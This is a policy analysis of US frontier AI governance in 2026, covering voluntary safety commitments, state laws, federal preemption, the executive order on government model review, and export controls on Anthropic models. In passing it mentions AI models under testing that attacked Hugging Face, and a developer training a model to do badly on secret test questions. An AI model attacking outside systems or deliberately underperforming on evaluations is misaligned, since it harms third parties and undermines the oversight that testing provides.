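A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must file a registration statement describing its business and its risks. If the statement contains a material falsehood, investors who lose money can sue, and they usually don't have to prove that the company lied on purpose. Fraud claims over other statements are harder to win because investors must prove intent or recklessness.

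Anthropic has filed such a statement. According to the nonprofits' complaint, the amended version of 10 November 2026 warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. A warning like this protects the company if the risk materialises, because investors can't easily claim they weren't told. A specific claim about safeguards can expose the company to lawsuits. If a developer falsely told investors that it tested every model before release, they could sue when the truth came out and the shares fell.

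US regulators have already used securities law against companies accused of making false claims about AI. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of it. Neither was a frontier developer, and the claims weren't about safety. There is no known securities case over a frontier developer's safety promises. Securities law also protects investors rather than the public, and investors may have no grounds to sue over a safety failure that never affects the share price.

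### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

The conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring are unusually specific, and they have unusual legal backing because a charity controlled the company. They include terms on safety that OpenAI had not previously owed any government:

- The charity keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can require safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
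- The committee's chair sits on the charity's board but not on the board of the business.
- On safety and security, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.

The California Attorney General's Office said it had obtained commitments that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and remain in California (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Shopifreaks, citing POLITICO, reported that the agreement was binding (*California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

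The power to stop a release goes further than SB 53, because OpenAI can't remove it by rewriting its Preparedness Framework. But the committee decides whether to use that power, and it isn't publicly known to have overruled management. The wording also focuses mainly on releases. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so blocking their release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

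Bonta sued the same company about a year after he allowed the restructuring, and named the charity as a defendant. His complaint is mainly about deception and public nuisance, so it may not test the restructuring terms. Other states will also find it hard to obtain safety terms in return for approving a restructuring, because most frontier developers have never belonged to a charity and don't need that approval.

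## Have voluntary arrangements delayed or weakened legislation?

Voluntary arrangements may have weakened some AI legislation in minor ways, but no major bill is known to have failed because companies had already made a promise. The politicians who vetoed or blocked AI bills mostly gave other reasons, and the US Senate had stalled on AI legislation before the Accord existed. OpenAI made the clearest attempt to substitute voluntary commitments for legal requirements in 2025, when it asked California to treat companies in certain voluntary schemes as if they had met the state's requirements.

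If a governor or legislator cited a voluntary scheme as a reason not to legislate, that would count as displacement. Lobbying on that ground would show that companies tried to displace a law, but not that they succeeded. A law that requires no more than companies already do suggests displacement only if a stricter one could otherwise have passed.

### The veto of SB 1047

California nearly enacted a stricter law in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to have a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or similar harm. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

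In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards even to the most basic uses of a large model.

The companies' letters had focused on other problems. OpenAI argued that the federal government should be the one to regulate frontier models, and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Meta objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with openly released models. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including the removal of penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made many of these changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed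 its costs.

Newsom shared the worry about innovation but rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He did not cite the White House or Seoul commitments as a reason for the veto. He did mention voluntary guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute was developing, but as an example of rules based on evidence, and in the same message he called for enforceable consequences for bad actors.

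Newsom's stated reasons may not have been his real ones. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill, as had much of the technology industry. Still, he had no obvious reason to omit the argument that companies were already taking care of the problem, since it would have helped justify his decision.

Voluntary commitments may have had more influence on SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's audits and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and required companies to publish and follow the kind of framework many already had. Without those frameworks, the drafters would have needed another template for the law. But Newsom had already refused to sign the stricter bill, so the frameworks may have helped a weak law pass rather than prevented a strong one.

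### OpenAI's proposal to count voluntary schemes as compliance

In March 2025, OpenAI suggested to the White House that companies could partner voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. It pointed to the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures and argued that complying with them would help China catch up.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, while the legislature was considering SB 53. It asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer either signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency such as CAISI.

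The Code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with a European law that carries large fines, whereas an agreement with CAISI carries no penalties. Suppose Larkfield had such an agreement and let the agency test its models, but never published a safety framework. Under OpenAI's proposal, it could still have told California that it had met the state's requirements. California would still have had a law, but Larkfield could have avoided it by joining a scheme that it was free to leave.

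OpenAI already had an agreement with CAISI and had signed the Code, so it would have benefited immediately. Its argument was reasonable, since a company that has described its safety tests to one regulator gains little by describing them to another in a different format. But this is a stronger argument for letting companies submit the same document to both regulators than for letting a voluntary agreement replace a legal duty.

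California adopted only a narrow version. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but failing to meet it violates California's law. The exception covers only incident reports, so a developer must still publish its framework. OpenAI welcomed the provision as a path towards harmonising state and federal rules.

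This looks like a mostly failed attempt to displace legislation. The part that survived does almost the opposite, because a voluntary federal standard could become enforceable against any company that chose it.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can also weaken state legislation by preempting it, with or without replacing it. After the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium in July 2025, President Trump tried to discourage state laws through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes.

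An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may change a legislator's mind. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. The 2024 law was not specifically about frontier models. In Utah, a Republican's bill on frontier developers cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If the letter stopped the bill, it did so through political pressure, and voluntary commitments had little to do with it.

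Trump also needed Congress for a national standard. In January his science adviser gave House members few details of the administration's planned proposal, as reported in Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). The administration released its framework on 20 March, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework exposed disagreements among Republicans over child safety, copyright and data centres, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

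In 2025, OpenAI proposed voluntary participation in exchange for relief from state law. Its federal blueprint of June 2026 instead proposed writing the states' requirements into national law and then overriding the states. California and New York had both enacted frontier laws by then, so OpenAI could no longer avoid binding rules altogether.

That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety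 group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to the freeze and warned that the industry would use it in court against state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, grew out of this draft. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill has no general freeze, and states could still apply their general laws and protect minors.

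| Federal proposal or action | What it would do to state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Block state AI laws for a decade | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Challenge state laws in court and withhold some grants | In force, but it repeals no state law |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Replace state laws with a light national standard | Congress has not enacted it |
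| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Copy state requirements nationally, then override the states | A company proposal |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Freeze state rules on model development for three years | A discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Treat state laws as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation | Proposed; critics dispute the FTC's authority |
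| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new state duties in three areas | Pending; Trahan is rewriting it to protect stricter state laws |

There is one sign that a voluntary scheme hindered a federal bill. When Trump ordered a voluntary review of frontier models in June 2026, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* called the order "another wrench in the works" for legislation. Senator Mike Rounds wanted "a few days" to put everything together again. But the article also described a deal that year as already hard to imagine. Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July, so any delay seems to have been short.

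### The Accord and the bill blocked in September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the Accord, a Republican senator reportedly objected to a bill that would have required safety reviews of AI models. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had blocked Virginia Democratic Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill. The exact day of the objection and the senator's reasons are unconfirmed. The reasons matter most, because the objection would be good evidence that the Accord displaced legislation if the senator had cited it, but very little evidence if the senator just disliked the bill.

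One senator can block a bill in this way because the Senate can pass it without a vote only if nobody objects. The bill can still pass after an objection, but its sponsors then need committee or floor time, and usually 60 votes to end debate.

Two weeks earlier, on 16 September, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to build in a "kill switch", which the companies would control. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, raised a similar objection, and his reasons are known. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better first, and that such an open-ended rule could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions.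 Paul proposed a bipartisan study committee, but Kennedy refused because another study could delay action. Paul's reported objections were about the bill's scope, and he could not have cited the Accord, which did not yet exist.

A larger Senate effort had also stalled by the morning of the signing. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had been negotiating a bill on the most serious AI risks. Early on 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said he was "frustrated".

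Senators might have known that the Accord was coming, but the disagreements predated it. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that negotiators differed over how far the bill should go. They were considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test their products. They were also discussing a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model's release, and a ban on states enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

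Even some supporters of regulation had doubts about that bill. Warner called it "well-intentioned" but thought too much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened, according to Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

The Accord could still have made it harder to revive the talks. Trump has since encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That is the closest a federal decision-maker has come to offering promises as an alternative to law. But on 14 September, before the Accord, Trump had said that existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign new rules. The Accord seems to have suited a position he already held.

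### Congress after the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but no federal frontier AI law had passed by 4 December. The Associated Press found no consensus on what a final bill should contain or whether it should override state laws. Proposals include federal safety standards, continuous outside evaluation and mandatory incident reporting.

House members have still taken several steps since the Accord. Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of her revised FRONTIER Act, which would leave stricter state laws in force. As Lau and colleagues note, Politico reported that the revision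 would also add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

The incoming Democratic majorities can't make law on their own. By Lau and colleagues' figures, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

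### Other explanations for the lack of a federal law

Party control explains much of what happened in Congress. Republicans controlled both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026, and many followed a president who opposed new rules. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes Cruz objecting even to guidance documents, which he compared to "something out of Orwell". A committee chair with that view had reason not to legislate even without company commitments, though Cruz was later willing to negotiate a safety bill. Party control can't explain why a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, or why Republican opposition helped defeat preemption in 2025.

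Opponents of regulation argue that restrictions would let China take the lead in AI, and this argument doesn't depend on voluntary commitments. Companies sometimes combine it with the argument for voluntary measures, as OpenAI did in March 2025 when it offered a voluntary partnership as a way to avoid state laws that it argued would help China.

Industry money probably mattered as well. In August 2025, investors at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman backed a new political group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. It is hard to tell how many votes such spending changes. Lobbying sometimes fails. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked him to veto.

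Some bills had very little support from the start. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the Accord, senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, where only one of the 28 members had cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Accord can't explain why the bill did not advance in the year before the Accord existed. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that senators also had almost no time left to act before the election.

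State legislation is also evidence against displacement as the main explanation. The companies' promises applied nationwide, yet California, New York and Illinois legislated while Congress did not, so something other than the promises must explain the difference. The promises may still have had a smaller effect, such as weakening a bill's text or losing it a few votes. The comparison also can't show the effect of the Accord, Trump's newest alternative to legislation, because all three states acted before it.

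### Would a national law be weaker?

A defender of the companies can reply that they now ask for government oversight. OpenAI's June blueprint called for binding national rules, and several industry leaders said in the autumn of 2026 that governments should help supervise AI development. A company that wanted voluntary commitments to replace law would presumably not call for binding rules.

Critics answer that this depends on what the federal law would replace. In 2024 two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, complained that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed SB 1047 when it was under consideration. A company can reduce its obligations by supporting a mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws. For example, a federal copy of California's law would not require the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

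The FRONTIER Act is stronger than the state frontier laws in some respects. It would require independent audits, which California and New York do not. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use by emergency order if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the three state frontier laws has an equivalent power. But in its July form the bill would stop states from adding to the rules if the federal ones proved inadequate. Doug Fiefia, the Utah bill's author, made this objection to the three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

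Industry groups say they want one rulebook because complying with many is expensive. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preempting state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The bill count covers AI legislation of every kind, but only three states have laws aimed at frontier developers, and those laws are worded similarly. The argument for a single rulebook is therefore weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general.

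Trahan's revision offers a way to tell the motives apart. A national minimum would benefit a company that mainly wants its careless rivals to take precautions, even if Illinois kept its audits, but it would do much less for one that mainly wants to escape stricter state laws. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said in December that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim, but that the country needed a harmonised approach. A national minimum would only partly provide that. The revised bill would also need a way to decide which state laws are stricter. For instance, if a state demanded faster incident reports but no audits, a company could argue that the federal law protected the public better overall.

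## Does voluntary government testing stay voluntary?

Government testing of frontier models is legally voluntary in the United States, but refusing it may be risky for a company. Within a month of the June 2026 order that set up a review of unreleased models, the Trump administration had used export law against two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models.

### The cancelled signing

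White House officials were intervening in releases before any order existed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and shared it with 50 organisations so they could fix flaws in their software. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House said it opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

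By early May, officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for reviewing new models. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but not to block its release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an executive order the next day. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

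Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry feared voluntary review could turn into a licensing system. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as modest as a federal response could be, and concluded that voluntary action was the limit of the administration's policy. They also warned that cancelling the order wouldn't keep the government out of AI, because officials would still get access to models "through back channels, on terms set case by case".

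Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The main change was that the government would get a model for up to 30 days instead of up to 90. Sacks called this a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, thought the rest was almost the same as the leaked draft.

### What the order provides for

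The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of Executive Order 14409. Suppose Larkfield has a new model and wants to take part:

1. Larkfield asks the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
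2. If the model is covered, Larkfield can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. Larkfield and officials together choose "trusted partners", which get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
4. Larkfield releases the model to everyone else when it is ready.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, and the public may get it much later. If Larkfield hands its model over on 1 March, the partners might receive it on 31 March and the public in May. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for choosing the partners. The process could therefore take much longer than 30 days, despite Sacks's assurance about delays.

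The definition of a covered model depends only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone design a biological virus but was bad at finding software flaws would fall outside the review. It is also unclear how large an improvement in hacking would count. Sacks said the order was for big jumps like Mythos, not minor updates, but the text doesn't make that distinction.

Section 3(c) is meant to answer the fear of licensing. Under it, nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause is narrower than Sacks's claim that the order "expressly forbids" such a system. It stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence, but not from using another law, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers untouched.

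### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. It had also developed Mythos 5, which it calls its strongest cybersecurity model. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The dispute involved a failure of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse.

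The directive covered foreign nationals. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person is in California, so blocking users abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic shut the models off for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check their citizenship.

Access to Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to certain US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that more than 100 institutions and all of Anthropic's employees regained access, so some employees had apparently lost it too.

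The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic gave it commitments. No statute required those commitments, so they were voluntary in the usual sense. But the controls had been in force for 18 days, and with its newest models off the market, Anthropic was in a poor position to bargain.

### The request about GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Announcing the change, Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

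OpenAI presented this as a request, and it could presumably have said no. But two weeks earlier, the government had put controls on the models of its competitor Anthropic. The Center for American Progress argues that those controls were an implicit threat to every developer. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

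| What officials did in 2026 | Could the company refuse? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed wider access to Mythos Preview, spring | Formally, perhaps; Anthropic had not said whether it would challenge them | Unclear |
| Put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | No | 18 days, with partial access to Mythos 5 after 14 |
| Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, June | Formally, yes | 12 days from limited preview to clearance |
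| Offered a review under the order, from August | Yes | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |

Both June interventions were shorter than the longest voluntary review. But a company can plan for a review it knows is coming, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

### Did the order lead to the coercion?

Within weeks, the government went from announcing a voluntary scheme to deciding which models the public could use. The order probably didn't cause this change, although the timing seemed to prove Sacks right.

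The Commerce Department acted under export law, which the order did not create or extend. The White House had also opposed wider access to Mythos Preview before Trump signed the order. The order's review didn't exist yet when Anthropic released Fable 5, because agencies had until 1 August to design it. The Center for American Progress says the administration punishes companies that don't comply with its requests, but on 9 June Anthropic could not have refused a review under the order.

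The order could still have had an indirect effect. It may have made officials more comfortable with the government seeing a model first. Within days of the signing, OpenAI had also publicly promised early access, which may have made it easier for officials to ask for a limited launch. This is hard to test because the same officials were alarmed about Mythos regardless of the order.

An earlier review might also have prevented the export controls. If government testers had examined Fable 5 in May, they might have found the problem with its safeguards, and Anthropic could have fixed it before anyone depended on the model. But the order's test measures how well a model can hack, not how well its safeguards hold up, so the testers might have missed the problem.

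The government would probably have used its export powers anyway. On 18 June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. This closely resembles the back-channel government that Frazier and Rozenshtein had expected if Trump never signed.

### Is it licensing in effect?

Ball called the order a mistake because it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". He objected even more to the secrecy. Most employees at AI companies don't have security clearances, so the people training a model might not know whether the rules covered it. He also doubted that intelligence agencies could do much in 30 days to make a model safer. By late June, in thezvi's summary, Ball thought the country had improvised a system of preapproval for new models, in which the White House would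 say no by default until it had worked out its rules.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation welcomed the order and was less worried that it would turn into licensing. He disliked the NSA's role and wanted the civilian testers at CAISI in charge, partly because foreign customers might not trust a model that an American spy agency had tested. He suggested that the NSA could keep its test questions secret and still let anyone submit a model for a score.

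Chilson thought the order might be an improvement, because the informal practice before it was already open to arbitrary decisions. But he worried that officials could use the lack of deadlines to favour some companies over others.

Mowshowitz thought the review was mandatory in practice, since a company that refused the president would suffer for it. He still preferred the review to nothing and wanted Congress to turn it into a proper law as soon as possible. He also suspected that the order mostly made public what was already happening in private.

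Much of this disagreement depends on what the order is compared with. The order is a step towards licensing compared with a government that leaves AI companies alone. After the events of June, the more realistic comparison is with a government that phones companies and issues export directives, and the order offers companies a little more predictability than that.

A real licensing system would also normally give companies protections they don't have now, including published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Tillipman (2026) adds in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the NSA director doesn't seem to need a developer's request before designating a model, and that officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". If the review is in effect a licence, a company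 that disagrees with the result has fewer remedies than an applicant for an ordinary licence.

### What is in the framework?

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went through it with invited companies. The order directed agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting.

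People briefed on the meetings gave an outline to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The review covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework defines neither term clearly.
- During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single agency runs the review.
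- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to public release.

The limit on employees might be the most burdensome part for a company that uses its newest models in its own research. The focus on nearly finished models is also a weakness, because it would miss internal research models like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in.

The framework excludes open models, so Larkfield could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, although nobody could recall the model after that. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies that the framework might cover open models later. Adding them would be an early sign of the expansion that opponents predicted.

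Mitchell's sources defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing. Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them, but much less sense for the definition of a covered model or the steps of the review. Chilson accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Hammond filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text.

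Smaller companies have a particular reason to object. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the text was still unpublished on 13 October.

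The review has also moved further from the independent civilian body that Hammond wanted. In November, two former officials said that the government had asked staff at the renamed CAISI to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some thought this could bring the center more influence and money, while critics feared that officials might change or suppress its findings.

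### Has any company said no?

There seem to be no reports of a company declining a review under the framework. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part. But the White House announced no agreements after the August meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company might have attended the briefing without submitting a model.

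No company has refused, which could mean that companies are happy to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the order, and Altman said it "gets the balance right". Tillipman notes that agreeing to a voluntary scheme is also the best argument against a mandatory one. But companies that were afraid to refuse would behave the same way. If a major developer released a powerful closed model without a review and the government did nothing, that would be better evidence that testing is voluntary.

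Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that companies might not opt in if officials hadn't briefed them, because they would know too little about the review. Their absence wouldn't tell us much about what happens to companies that refuse, particularly as the framework seems likely to leave out companies with less advanced models.

The closest example of a refusal is Anthropic's contract dispute with the Defense Department earlier in 2026. It was about how the government could use the company's models, so it isn't a direct test of the review. The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures. Months later, according to Lawfare, the company was still missing from the list of AI firms approved for the department's classified networks, so other developers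 saw that a company could lose business even after a favourable ruling.

### A condition of government business

Tillipman, who studies government contracts, thinks the review could become compulsory even if the order's disclaimer is sincere. The major developers all sell to the federal government and want to sell more, and an agency doesn't need licensing powers to refuse to buy models that haven't been reviewed.

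Suppose an agency wants an AI system to check its software for flaws, and Larkfield and a competitor both bid. At first, the agency might give a few extra points to a bidder whose model has been through the government's review. Larkfield could skip the review and still win with a better product. A few years later, the agency might refuse to consider any model that hasn't been reviewed. Without a review, Larkfield could still sell to everyone else, but it would lose a very large customer.

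The pressure can also reach companies that never deal with the government directly. A contractor that builds its product on Larkfield's model may need Larkfield to meet the government's terms in order to meet them itself.

Tillipman's main precedent is FedRAMP, the government's security approval for cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies, soon became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services, and later got its own statute. But FedRAMP's requirements were public from early on, and Tillipman worries that this review will become a requirement in practice while its criteria stay secret.

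The NSA's double role makes this worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, because these centres don't depend on AI developers for money. It also recommends publishing criteria for trusted partners. There are none now, so a bank that doesn't get early access to a model can't tell what it would need to change.

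### A bill to make the review compulsory

On 10 November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the voluntary review legally required. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could extend that by another 30, and a company could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations.

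Like the order, the bill has a 30-day period and relies on the NSA, but it would also cover help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Sacks reportedly warned about this kind of step from voluntary practice to law. But the bill is still before two House committees, and Gottheimer might have wanted mandatory reviews even if Trump had never signed the order.

The compulsory version would treat companies better in one way, because a developer could release its model if the government didn't finish its review in time. In June, OpenAI had no such deadline and had to wait for the administration's go-ahead.

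## How did voluntary schemes turn out in other industries?

Some voluntary schemes in other industries became legal duties, some never did, and some failed and had to be replaced by law. Studies of whether such schemes changed companies' behavior have found mixed and often disappointing results. These cases are too few to show how often voluntary commitments become law, but they give some idea of what helps them do so.

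### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

In 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a framework for managing the risk of cyberattacks. NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It sorts security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

Liu describes how this guidance became compulsory for federal agencies. Each agency already had an official in charge of information security and an inspector general who audited its security every year. In 2016 officials reorganized the audit questions around the framework's five functions, and they didn't need a new law to do it. Auditors were therefore judging agencies by the framework a year before anyone told the agencies to follow it.

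President Trump signed Executive Order 13800 on 11 May 2017. It said that each agency head "shall use" the framework and report on the agency's risks within 90 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, agency heads were already responsible by law for managing these risks. Liu writes that the White House budget office could flag or cut the technology budget of an agency that did badly.

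The order did not bind the companies NIST had written the framework for. The White House said it was applying the standards "recommended for private industry" to government, and the framework is still voluntary for private infrastructure companies. Some have good reasons to follow it anyway. Federal contractors face purchasing rules based on it, and in states including Ohio and Utah, organisations that follow a recognised standard have a defence if someone sues them over a data breach.

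This makes the framework a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears. A president can order agencies to buy only models that have passed a review, but telling a developer how to run its own laboratory is harder. Liu also gives no evidence that agencies became harder to hack, so the case shows how guidance becomes mandatory but not whether it works.

### The European code on disinformation

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. Their promises included making political advertising more transparent and acting against fake accounts. The companies reported on their own progress, and the European Commission complained in 2020 that they were applying the Code inconsistently. A stronger version followed in 2022.

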